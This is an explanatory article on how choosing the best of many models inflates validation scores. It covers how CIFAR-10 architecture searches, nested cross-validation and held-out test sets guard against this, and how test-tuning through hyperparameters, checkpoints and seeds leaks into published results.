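# Validation and test sets in automated model selection: how benchmark overfitting is prevented and measured

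## Training, validation and test sets, and why picking a winner inflates its score

Automated model selection is the use of a program to train many versions of a machine-learning model and keep the one that scores best on data held back from training. The versions may differ in their settings, their internal structure, or both, and one search may try anything from a few dozen to many thousands. A score on a finite set of examples depends partly on luck, and the version with the best score tends to have had good luck, so its score is too high on average. Data that the search never uses gives a figure without this bias, which is why the standard textbook advice is to keep separate validation and test sets. Much of the evidence on how large the error gets when people ignore that advice comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

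### The three sets, and what a search does with them

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs labelled with what they show. Practitioners divide the labelled examples into three sets. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the labels in the training set well. Practitioners keep the validation set out of training and use it to compare models. Once they have made their final choice of model, they score it on the test set.

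People want to know a model's population accuracy, the accuracy it would have on unlimited new data from the same source. Nobody can compute this for real photographs, but accuracy on 10,000 test images estimates it, much as an opinion poll estimates a vote. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* that, by standard statistical results, the test score is a good estimate as long as the model does not depend on the test set. Nearly all problems with test scores arise when the model does depend on it.

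Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how large a step each update takes), the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and the number of training steps. A candidate is one complete choice of architecture, hyperparameters and random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Hyperparameter optimization is an automated search over the training settings. The simplest methods try every point on a grid or draw settings at random, while Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to propose the next candidate. Neural architecture search instead searches over the network's structure, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect. Both kinds of search train each candidate, score it on the validation set, and replace the best candidate so far (the "incumbent"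 in the literature) whenever a new one beats it.

### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created it from a larger collection known as 80 million tiny images, and paid students to label the pictures. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 6,000 images in each, and an official division into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The test set contains 1,000 randomly chosen images from each class. There is no official validation set, and TensorFlow's ready-to-load copy has the same two splits. Anyone who wants to tune a model on CIFAR-10 must either set aside some of the training images, often 5,000, and train on the rest, or take the lazy route of tuning on the test score.

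Networks train quickly on such small images, so model builders often searched for architectures on CIFAR-10 and then scaled the promising designs up to ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. That count excludes the many unpublished evaluations behind each paper.

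### How much luck the winner carries

A candidate with a population accuracy of 95% has a 95% chance of classifying each randomly drawn test image correctly. Its score on n independent images has a standard error (the typical gap between the score and the population accuracy) of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.218 percentage points for p = 0.95 and n = 10,000. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) reports results for models trained on repeated resamples of the data for several tasks, including CIFAR-10. On the classification tasks, the spread of the scores was close to what the formula predicts. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) gives a 95% confidence interval of 95.5% to 96.3% for a CIFAR-10 model that scored 95.9%, which also fits the formula, since the interval extends about two standard errors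 each way.

Suppose a search trains 30 candidates, all with a population accuracy of exactly 95%, and their errors are independent. Each score is 95 plus an error, so the highest score belongs to the candidate with the largest error, just as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes for the winning bidder at an auction. On average the winner's score is too high by σ × m, where σ is the standard error and m is the expected maximum of k draws, one per candidate, from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). With thousands of images, the errors follow a bell curve closely enough for this to work. The table in *Expected values of normal order statistics* puts m at 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.04 for 30. For longer searches, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and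 colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for 1,000 draws.

| Equally good candidates, independent errors | Multiplier m | Winner's inflation, 10,000 images | Winner's inflation, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 points | 0.47 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.44 points | 0.63 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.71 points | 1.00 points |

The last column is for a 5,000-image validation set, where the standard error is 0.308 points. Going from 30 candidates to 1,000 takes 33 times as much training and raises the inflation by a factor of about 1.6. Halving the number of images raises it by a factor of 1.4 without any extra computing, so the size of the evaluation set deserves at least as much attention as the length of the search. These amounts are large enough to matter, since Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total variation from sampling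 and arbitrary choices is about as large as the individual improvements that papers publish.

With very small validation sets, luck can outweigh real differences between candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) ran an automated search over the instructions given to a language model and scored the candidates on either 16 or 256 validation items. On one task, where the candidates barely differed, the searches with 16 items returned instructions that appeared 5 points better than the starting ones on validation but were actually 1.6 points worse. The validation scores overstated the gain by 6.6 points with 16 items and by 2.4 points with 256. The arithmetic predicts a larger overstatement with fewer items, but the difference here could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

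The problem also occurs outside machine learning. At auctions it is called the winner's curse, and *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general version for any decision that ranks options by uncertain estimates.

### Why real searches inflate less

The table assumes independent errors and equally good candidates. Real searches satisfy neither assumption, and both departures bring the figure down.

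Candidates from one search resemble each other and fail on many of the same images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) looked at 20 random configurations from DARTS, a neural architecture search method, on CIFAR-10. The models had a mean accuracy of 96.8%, and on average two of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images. If their mistakes were independent, that figure would be about 93.8% (0.968² + 0.032²). The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the errors of any two candidates. An easy sample of images raises every candidate's score together and gives none an edge, so selection inflates the winner's score only through luck specific to each candidate. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.6, the 0.44 points for 30 candidates become 0.28.

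When candidates differ in true quality, the winner's score is inflated less, because part of its lead is real. *Decision System Engineering* uses the term reliability, λ, for the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. If true quality also follows a bell curve, the winner leads the average score by m standard deviations of the scores, and on average a share 1 − λ of that lead is luck. The average inflation is therefore √(1 − λ) × σ × m. If population accuracies vary by as much as the measurement error does (λ = 0.5), the 0.44-point inflation falls to 0.31 points. If they vary with a standard deviation of one point, it falls below 0.1 points.

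Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated a choice among three options with noisy estimates. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and the chance of picking the best option is 0.33. When the true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the excess falls to 0.54 and the chance rises to 0.73. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 0.98. The original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation. A hyperparameter search relies on being near the widely spaced end of this range. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, state the assumption that true differences between settings are larger than the accidental differences that come from the particular sample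 of images.

### Why untouched data gives an honest score

Suppose the researcher scores the winner on the test images only after the search has finished. Luck on the validation images helped the winner get selected, but luck on the test images played no part, so there is no reason to expect that luck to be good. The winner's chance of being right on each test image equals its population accuracy, so its expected test score does too. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) rely on this in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* when they use a separate holdout set to estimate a selected model's true error without bias.

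In the example with 30 equal candidates and 5,000 validation images, the winner scores about 95.6% on the validation set and, on average, 95.0% on the test set. The test score still has its ordinary standard error of 0.218 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The 0.6-point drop occurs because the validation score was too high, not because anything is wrong with the model.

The argument fails once a test score influences a later choice. A researcher who dislikes the result, changes the learning rate and scores again on the same 10,000 images is using them as a validation set, even if they are labelled a test set. Adaptive reuse means scoring models repeatedly on the same data when later models depend on earlier scores. The formal guarantees for it are much weaker than for a list of candidates fixed in advance. Test-tuning means choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints (copies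 of the model saved partway through training) or seeds by their score on the same test set used for the paper's reported results.

### Four ways to measure the damage

Studies of this problem use similar names for different measurements. In an invented example that helps distinguish them, a search tries three candidates in the order A, B, C.

| Candidate | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Population accuracy |
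|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| B | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| C | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.1 |

A researcher who selects on the validation set picks B, which has the best validation score, and reports its test accuracy of 94.8. A researcher who selects on the test set picks C and reports 95.4. The 0.6-point difference is the test-tuning gain, defined as the test accuracy of the candidate chosen on the test set minus that of the candidate chosen on the validation set, from the same pool. Fregonara and colleagues note that the gain can't be negative, because the candidate chosen on the test set has the highest test score in the pool. They measured gains of 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which used the records of automated searches on 58 other classification datasets, reports gains of 0.11 points after 2 candidates, 0.13 after 10 and 0.27 after 80.

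The honest researcher's candidate, B, scored 95.3 on the validation set and 94.8 on untouched data. This validation–test gap of 0.5 is the winner's inflation from the earlier calculation, as seen in one search. Some papers call the gap meta-overfitting. It does no harm if the researcher reports the test score.

Test-set overfitting, in the strict sense, means that test scores exceed population accuracy because choices depended on the test set. The adaptivity gap, test accuracy minus population accuracy, measures it for a single model. C's gap is 95.4 − 95.1 = 0.3 points, which is half of the test-tuning gain. The other half is a real improvement, since C's population accuracy is 0.3 points higher than B's. A test-tuning gain alone therefore doesn't show how much of the gain is inflation.

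Overtuning is a loss of actual quality, and it can happen without anyone touching the test set. After the first trial, A was the best-so-far candidate. B then replaced it because B had a higher validation score, but B's population accuracy is 94.8 and A's is 94.9. The search would have done better to stop after one candidate, and the overtuning is 0.1 points. C is the best of the three, but it does not affect the overtuning because its validation score of 95.0 never beat B's, so it was never the best-so-far candidate. Schneider and colleagues use a separate measure, test regret, for the gap between the selected candidate and the best one the search tried, which here is 0.3 points.

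Anyone with the records of a search can compute the test-tuning gain and the validation–test gap. The adaptivity gap and overtuning depend on population accuracy, so researchers have to estimate them from more data, which for an old benchmark usually means collecting a new test set. Recht and colleagues break the difference between a model's old and new test scores into the adaptivity gap, ordinary sampling error in the new set, and a distribution gap, which is the change in accuracy caused by drawing the new images from a slightly different source. If C scored 92.4 on newly collected images, its score would have dropped 3.0 points, but only 0.3 of that would be overfitting. Nobody could work out that share from C's two test scores alone.

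## Protocols that keep the test set out of an automated search

An automated search has to train hundreds or thousands of candidates without using the test images. CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, so a careful researcher holds out some of the training images and does some extra training runs. Most published searches follow this outline but differ in how many images they hold out and how they get from the search scores to a final model.

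### A clean search on CIFAR-10

1. Take a random 5,000 of the 50,000 training images as the validation set and train on the other 45,000. Keep this split for the whole search, and store the 10,000 test images where the search program cannot read them.
2. Decide the selection rule before the first run: how many candidates to train, for how long, and which validation score counts. Accuracy goes up and down from one epoch (one pass through the training images) to the next, so a researcher who chooses afterwards between the last epoch's score and the best epoch's score has one more chance to pick a lucky number.
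3. Run the search. The program trains each candidate on the 45,000 images, and the only feedback it receives is validation accuracy.
4. Retrain a shortlist, perhaps the 20 best candidates, with new random seeds, and choose the one with the highest average validation accuracy. Candidates at the top of the list got there partly through lucky seeds, and new seeds remove that part of their luck. The luck that comes from the particular 5,000 validation images remains.
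5. Train the winner again on all 50,000 images. The extra data usually helps a little. Since no held-out images remain to show when to stop, the number of epochs must come from the earlier steps.
6. Repeat this final training with several seeds, score every resulting model on the test images, and report the mean and the spread. Change nothing afterwards.

The last step uses the test images several times, which is harmless as long as the researcher reports every run. Keeping only the best seed is tuning on the test set. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, trained the winning architectures of three searches with ten seeds each. The average test errors were 2.78%, 2.85% and 3.03%, and the best seeds had 2.62%, 2.71% and 2.85%. The best seed's error was 0.14 to 0.18 points below the average, or about 1.5 standard deviations, close to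 the 1.54 expected for the best of ten normal draws.

A difference of this size can decide a comparison. Li and Talwalkar compared the 2.85% from the best seed of a simple random search with the published 2.89% of ENAS, a leading search method at the time, and concluded that random search does at least as well. But the random search averaged 3.03%, which is worse than 2.89%. ENAS's average over ten seeds is unknown because its inventors published a single figure.

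The spread over seeds also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which images are in the test set. All ten models are tested on the same 10,000 images, so averaging their results doesn't reduce this uncertainty. For a model with an error of 2.8%, it adds a standard error of about 0.16 points, more than the seed-to-seed spread of any of the three architectures. It matters less when comparing two models on the same test set.

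### How published searches divided the images

The early architecture searches mostly held out 5,000 training images for validation. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) trained one network, the controller, to propose the structure of others, and rewarded it according to their validation accuracy. It used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), which produced the NASNet models, used the same split. Evolutionary searches repeatedly copy a good architecture, change the copy at random and train it. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) and *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) also held out 5,000 images. *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* (2017) held out 7,500, then retrained its winner on all 50,000.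 *Sampled Training and Node Inheritance for Fast Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) held out 20% of the training images to keep the test data out of the evolutionary process. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) held out half, and *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020), a benchmark of search methods, adopted the same split.

| Search | Training images | Validation images | Standard error of a validation score, for a model that is 95% accurate |
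|---|---|---|---|
| Early reinforcement-learning and evolutionary searches | 45,000 | 5,000 | 0.31 points |
| *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* | 42,500 | 7,500 | 0.25 points |
| *Sampled Training and Node Inheritance for Fast Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.22 points |
| Liu and colleagues; Dong and Yang | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0.14 points |

Larger validation sets rank the candidates with less noise, but leave fewer images for training each one. Dong and Yang's results for a ResNet, a standard hand-designed network, show how much accuracy is lost. The network scored 90.83% when trained on 25,000 images and validated on the other 25,000, and 93.97% on the test set when trained on all 50,000. The validation–test gap is negative here because the extra training data raises accuracy by much more than any lucky selection inflates the validation score. Losing three points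 during the search does no harm if every candidate loses about the same, but the search can pick the wrong architecture if the one that learns best from 25,000 images is not the one that learns best from 50,000.

DARTS needs a large validation set because it uses those images for training. Each connection in its network computes a weighted blend of possible operations, such as convolutions of different sizes, and gradient descent adjusts the blend weights instead of the method scoring separate candidates. The program alternates between improving the network's own weights on training images and improving the blend weights on validation images. When it finishes, it keeps only the operations with the largest blend weights. Liu and colleagues ran this search four times, trained the four resulting architectures from scratch for 100 epochs, and chose the one with the best validation accuracy. They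 never used the test set for the search or for this choice.

Liu and colleagues also tried removing the split, so that the program fitted both the network weights and the blend weights to all the images. When it alternated between the two, the best architecture from four runs had a test error of 4.16%. When it adjusted both at once, the error was 3.56%. With the split it was 2.76%, and the best of 24 randomly drawn architectures reached 3.29%. The researchers suspect that without separate images the blend weights overfit the training data. All four figures come from a test set not used in the search, so the experiment shows that a validation split can improve the architecture itself, as well as prevent an inflated score.

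NAS-Bench-201 is a table of results for all 15,625 architectures in a small search space, which lets researchers simulate a search by looking up scores. Dong and Yang split CIFAR-10 differently from CIFAR-100, which has the same format but 100 classes. For CIFAR-100, they kept all 50,000 training images for training and divided the 10,000 test images into 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Candidates therefore train on the full training set during the search, and the ResNet's validation and test scores are close (70.42% and 70.86%). The smaller test set makes the final score noisier, raising the standard error from 0.44 to 0.63 points at 73% accuracy, which is about the best in the table. Picking an architecture by these validation scores and then reporting its accuracy on the official CIFAR-100 test set is also risky, because half of those test images were used to choose it.

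Some searches do not keep a separate test set. *Improving the sample-efficiency of neural architecture search with reinforcement learning* (2021) describes using 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 10,000 for validating architectures. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so none are left for a final test.

### Shortlists, final rounds and repeated searches

Training thousands of full-size networks would take too much compute, so searches train small versions briefly and rank those. The NASNet search trained each of its 20,000 candidates for 20 epochs, then trained the top 250 to convergence and picked the winner from them. Real and colleagues trained 20,000 candidates for 25 epochs each, then enlarged the best 20 and trained them for 600 epochs. The final round took 12,000 epochs against 500,000 for the search, so it added little compute even though the networks were larger. Real and colleagues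 chose the architecture with the highest validation accuracy, named it AmoebaNet-A, and reported its test accuracy.

Ranking candidates after brief training can put them in the wrong order. Li and Talwalkar repeated the DARTS search and trained the four resulting architectures for 100 epochs and then for 600.

| DARTS run | Test error after 100 epochs | Test error after 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|
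| 1 | 7.63% | 2.92% |
| 2 | 7.67% | 2.77% |
| 3 | 8.38% | 3.00% |
| 4 | 7.51% | 3.05% |

Run 4 has the lowest error after 100 epochs and the highest after 600. Choosing at 100 epochs, as Liu and colleagues did, would have raised the error by 0.28 points here. Li and Talwalkar therefore trained the finalists for 600 epochs, which increased the compute needed for the choice from one GPU-day to six.

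Li and Talwalkar's search followed the three stages of the DARTS paper. In the first, the program searches with small networks. In the second, it retrains the best architecture from each of several runs from scratch at full size and selects one. The third trains that architecture with ten seeds. For CIFAR-10, they made the second-stage choice on test errors. The new seeds in the third stage correct for a lucky seed in the second, but the architecture may still have been chosen partly because it happened to do well on those test images. The resulting bias is probably small, because the errors of the 20 candidates, four from each of five versions of the search, ranged from 2.83% to 4.00%, a much wider range than chance could produce with 10,000 images. Their description of the first stage is inconsistent. In the main text the program scores architectures on the test set, and in the appendix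 it uses the validation set. On their other benchmark, a language-modelling task, they made the second-stage choice on validation scores.

A finalist can also be tuned further before its test. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained 12,800 architectures, took the one with the best validation accuracy, ran a small grid search over its learning rate and three other training settings, and computed the test accuracy of the result only once. But they did this for several versions of the search, and their results table lists four test errors, from 3.65% to 6.01%. Each is a fair estimate by itself. Quoting only the lowest means choosing by test score, although the gaps between the four are far larger than luck would explain.

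Searches over whole learning algorithms add another validation stage. AutoML-Zero evolves complete learning algorithms, and another such search produced Lion, an optimizer (the rule that updates a network's weights during training). The Lion search passed its candidates through a "funnel" of successive selections before the final evaluation. By that point, thousands of candidates have scored well partly by luck on the quick evaluations that guide the search, and scoring them again on other data exposes those that did well only by luck. The extra stage can also test whether an algorithm works outside the small tasks on which the program found it, which scores on those same tasks can't show. In an architecture search, a researcher could likewise reserve 5,000 of the 45,000 training images solely for judging the shortlist. This would remove the luck that new random seeds don't, but leave slightly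 fewer images for training.

The result of an automated search depends on its random seed, even when the final round is careful. Li and Talwalkar's best method, a random search in which all candidates share one set of weights, found an architecture with an average error of 2.85%. When they repeated the whole search five times with other seeds, they got errors between 2.86% and 3.00%. The average over all six searches was 2.92%, so the 2.85% they reported came from the best of the six. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* addressed this problem by reporting two numbers from five evolutionary runs. The run with the best validation accuracy produced a model with a test accuracy of 94.6%, and the average over the five was 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first number is a fair score for that model, and the second is a better forecast of what a single run will produce. The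 researchers also settled their statistical analysis before seeing the results, and used validation accuracy to choose between runs as well as within each run.

### Nested cross-validation

A researcher with 50,000 images can easily hold out 5,000 for validation, but if a medical dataset has only 100 patients, a validation set of 10 would be almost useless. Cross-validation gets more out of small datasets by using every example for validation once. The researcher divides the data into, say, five equal parts called folds and trains the candidate five times, each time leaving out a different fold and scoring the candidate on it. The candidate's final score is the average of the five.

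A cross-validation average is still a score on finite data, so picking the candidate with the highest average inflates the score. Suppose a coin toss decides the labels of 100 patients. No model can do better than 50% on new patients, and each cross-validation score has a standard error of about 5 points. The best of 30 candidates with independent errors will score about 60% (50 + 2.04 × 5), even though the labels contain no signal. Fregonara and colleagues cite Varma and Simon (2006) and Cawley and Talbot (2010) for this inflation under cross-validation, and Nagler and colleagues (2024) for the same effect with a single fixed split.

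Nested cross-validation removes the bias by wrapping a second loop around the first. The outer loop sets aside one fold of the data at a time. The inner loop runs the entire search on the remaining data, using its own cross-validation to compare candidates. The researcher then trains the best candidate on all the remaining data and scores it on the outer fold, which was not used to choose it. The final estimate is the average score across the outer folds. In the coin-toss example, it comes out near 50%.

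The five outer rounds may well choose five different winners, so the estimate describes the procedure of searching and then training, not any one model. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the inner procedure once more on all the data. The outer loop does not affect which model this produces, so someone who does not need an estimate of its accuracy can leave the loop out.

The main objection to nesting is the compute it requires. With 30 candidates, five inner folds and five outer folds, it takes 750 training runs just to compare the candidates, against 30 with a single validation split. One of the evolutionary searches by Real and colleagues used 450 GPUs for about seven days. Repeating it for five outer folds would take more than 15,000 GPU-days, even with a single validation split inside each.

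Whether the outer loop is worth the extra computation depends mostly on the amount of data. If someone compared 30 equally good candidates by cross-validation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, at 95% accuracy the standard error would be about 0.1 points and the winner's score would be inflated by about 0.2 points, or less if the candidates make similar mistakes. With 100 examples, the inflation was ten points. A large dataset usually has a test set anyway, and a single evaluation on an untouched test set can replace the outer loop. Nesting is worthwhile when there are few data, many candidates and no separate test set.

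### Baselines and the Lindauer–Hutter checklist

Even when the test set is kept out of the search, the test score doesn't show how much of the result came from the search method, the range of architectures it chose from, or the recipe for training the final model. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, cite an experiment on the DARTS search space in which better training techniques, a wider network and longer training improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3 points in total, while choosing the best architecture gained less than 1 point.

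"Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search" gives a 14-item checklist that covers releasing code, comparing methods and reporting details. It recommends splitting any validation set from the training set and using the test set only for the final score. It accepts choosing among several finished architectures on validation data as part of a method, provided that the time this takes is counted. If a method runs k searches and then validates the k results, its total time is k × (search time + validation time), plus the final training time when the goal is a trained model. By this rule, DARTS takes five GPU-days to find an architecture and 6.5 to produce a trained model. Its results table lists four GPU-days and gives the other times separately in a note.

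Lindauer and Hutter also want researchers to report how they chose the search method's own settings and to count the time this took. A remark such as "we slightly tuned the hyperparameters" is too vague for anyone to repeat the tuning. They also ask for the mean and standard deviation over several runs with different seeds, and for results as a function of computing time, because the best method after one day may not be the best after ten.

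Two simple baselines are recommended for measuring how much the search itself contributes. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it without scoring it, so its expected accuracy is the average of the search space. Random search draws many architectures, scores each one, and keeps the best. For a fair comparison, random search should run for as long as the method under study and score its candidates in the same way.

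The strength of the baseline can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues reported a test error of 2.76% for DARTS, against 3.29% for the best of 24 random architectures. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about the same computing time as their own DARTS run and stopped weak candidates early. They trained every candidate for one epoch, continued the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 epochs. This let them try more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days, and the best had an error of 3.03%, against 2.78% for DARTS. Their random search with shared weights reached 2.85%, only 0.07 points behind DARTS and less than one standard deviation across seeds. Its average over six searches was 2.92%, which suggests that DARTS was still slightly ahead.

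A search can also look better than it is when its baseline uses much less computation. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, random search reached 87.3% accuracy, while evolutionary runs averaged 94.1% in the same running time on the same hardware. But random search produced mostly small networks that trained quickly, and it used only about 0.2% of the computation of the average evolutionary run.

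### Hidden labels

Rules for keeping the test set out of a search depend on the researcher's self-control. The organisers of some benchmarks enforce them by publishing the test examples without labels and scoring submitted predictions on a server. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, works this way. Kaggle adds a further safeguard to its competitions by splitting the hidden labels into a public and a private part. People who evaluate AI agents also hide the final evaluation from the agents.

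Hidden test labels protect a benchmark only when researchers use the evaluation server. Fregonara and colleagues found that researchers often tune and report on the public validation data instead, both for GLUE and for ImageNet, whose organisers also withhold the test labels. The validation set then serves as the test set, and in many papers no new validation set replaces it. Real and colleagues avoided this in their ImageNet experiments by taking 50,000 images from the training set for validation and saving the official validation set for the final test. CIFAR-10's test labels are not withheld, since they are included in the download with the images.

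### Honest scores for poor choices

Keeping the test set out of the search makes the reported accuracy trustworthy, but it does not ensure that the search picks a good architecture. When Dong and Yang ran DARTS on the NAS-Bench-201 search space, it settled on an architecture whose connections pass their input along unchanged, which scored 54.30% on the CIFAR-10 test set. The best architecture in the benchmark scores 94.37%. The 54.30% is a valid measurement of a poor architecture. Dong and Yang suggest that the original DARTS settings may not suit their search space, and protecting the test set would not have fixed that.

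It is also harder to choose among the best architectures. Dong and Yang found a high correlation between validation and test accuracy across all 15,625 architectures, but it dropped sharply when they looked only at the best ones. Good architectures differ little in true accuracy, so their ranking depends more on chance. Across 500 simulated runs on CIFAR-10, random search averaged 93.70% test accuracy and the evolutionary method of Real and colleagues averaged 93.92%, both slightly below the hand-designed ResNet's 93.97%.

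A protocol for one search also cannot control how later researchers use the same test set. A team may follow every rule above and publish a test score it computed only once. The next team adopts the design because it scored well, then tests its own variant on the same 10,000 images. Neither team used the test set during a search, but the second team's starting point depends on a test score. Lindauer and Hutter wrote that more than 300 papers on architecture search had appeared since the first one to use reinforcement learning, and that CIFAR-10 and one language dataset still dominated their experiments. They saw a big risk that the methods themselves would overfit to those two datasets.

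Tables of precomputed results let everyone look up the best architecture in advance, and Dong and Yang point out that someone could design a search method to favour it. On CIFAR-10, for example, limiting the number of shortcut connections would steer the search toward ResNet-like networks, which do well there, but the method might then fail on other datasets. They ask users not to build in preferences for particular operations, to use the published scores without retraining under other settings, and to report several runs, but the table itself cannot enforce these rules.

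## How test results get into published scores

Test accuracy influences published scores in five common ways, none of which involves training on the test images.

| Route | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Compares learning rates or other settings by test accuracy and keeps the best |
| Checkpoint selection | Scores the model on the test set after every epoch and reports the highest score |
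| Seed selection | Trains one model with several random seeds and reports the best test score |
| Several finalists | Tests several finished models and reports or emphasises only the best |
| Inheritance | Adopts an architecture, setting or training recipe that an earlier team chose by test accuracy |

Submitting models privately to a public leaderboard is one way to test several finalists. Near-duplicates of test images in CIFAR-10's training set also raise scores, but through a flaw in the data rather than a choice by the researcher.

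### Why validation splits become test sets

ImageNet and GLUE withhold their test labels, so researchers who score models themselves use the public validation data. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, and GLUE's is called the development set. Earlier papers report accuracy on these data, so a new paper has to do the same for readers to compare its results with theirs.

Once everyone reports scores on the validation set, researchers need a third set to tune fairly. This set has to come out of the training data, which either lowers accuracy somewhat or requires an extra training run at the end. A team that skips this step saves computing time and gets a slightly higher score, so careful teams are at a disadvantage. Fregonara and colleagues point out that a new model tuned on separate data looks worse than it should beside published models tuned on the test set, which makes the new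 work harder to publish. They hypothesize that models have become so expensive to train that researchers now consider it reasonable to compare one test-tuned model with another.

### Tuning hyperparameters on the reported set

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, must be trained further on each GLUE task, and its performance depends on settings such as the learning rate. According to Fregonara and colleagues, BERT's developers searched these settings exhaustively and kept "the model that performs best on the development set". This is ordinary validation if the reported score comes from the GLUE server, but test-tuning if it comes from that development set.

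Developers can also tune hyperparameters through an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient of a model at a time to show what each contributes. Fregonara and colleagues give two examples in which developers present a hyperparameter search as an ablation on ImageNet's validation images: timm, a widely used library of image models, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. An ablation table is a good way to describe what each setting does, but it becomes a problem when developers build the final model from the best row of each table and report its accuracy on the same images.

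Koleiev and colleagues (2026), cited by Fregonara and colleagues, deliberately tuned a model on the test data of public leaderboards for ADMET prediction, the task of predicting how the body absorbs, processes and excretes a drug and whether the drug is toxic. The model reached the top ranks. This shows that tuning on test data is enough to reach those ranks, but not that the other top entrants did the same.

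### Keeping the best checkpoint

PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for neural networks, has an official example for training on ImageNet, `main.py`. By default it trains a network for 90 epochs and scores it on the validation images after each one. Whenever the accuracy exceeds the previous best, the program saves a copy of the network as `model_best.pth.tar`. It loads only training and validation folders, and it prints the validation results with the prefix "Test:". A user who reports the accuracy of the saved best model has therefore chosen one checkpoint out of 90 using the same images that produced the reported score.

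The resulting inflation is probably small. At 76% accuracy, a score on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.19 points. The learning rate drops for the last time after epoch 60. If the remaining 30 checkpoints were equally good and made independent errors, the best of them would score 2.04 × 0.19 = 0.39 points too high on average. But they are snapshots of one network that is barely changing, and they get most of the same images wrong, so the actual inflation must be well below that. The program also saves the latest checkpoint after every epoch, so a user can avoid the bias simply by deciding beforehand to report the last one.

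Meta's *main_finetune.py* does something similar for MAE, an image model that first learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. After each epoch, the program prints the accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which it labels "test images", and the maximum so far. It saves checkpoints regardless of their scores and logs every epoch's accuracy. The code alone doesn't show whether a published MAE score is the maximum or the last value, but anyone with the log can find both. Fregonara and colleagues found the same use of "test" for validation images in the code of DeiT and BEiT, two other image models. They also report that the developers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, kept only the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported results on that same split.

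### Picking the best random seed

Researchers can easily tune the random seed by accident, because every new training run can use a different one. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured the seed's effect by training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds and no other changes. Each of these runs took 30 seconds, and another 500 runs lasted a minute each, long enough for accuracy to stop improving. For ImageNet, Picard fine-tuned pretrained networks with 50 seeds each.

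| Experiment | Seeds | Mean accuracy ± standard deviation | Worst seed | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30-second runs | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, one-minute runs | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pretrained with labels | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
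| ImageNet, vision transformer pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

In the 30-second runs, most seeds scored within a quarter of a point of the average, but the best and worst were 1.82 points apart. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers would treat a difference of that size as a real advance. The best seed scored 0.81 points above the average, close to what a normal distribution would produce. The best of 10,000 normal draws lies about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, which would be 0.89 points here. A researcher who tries only ten seeds and keeps the best can expect a score about 0.35 points above the average.

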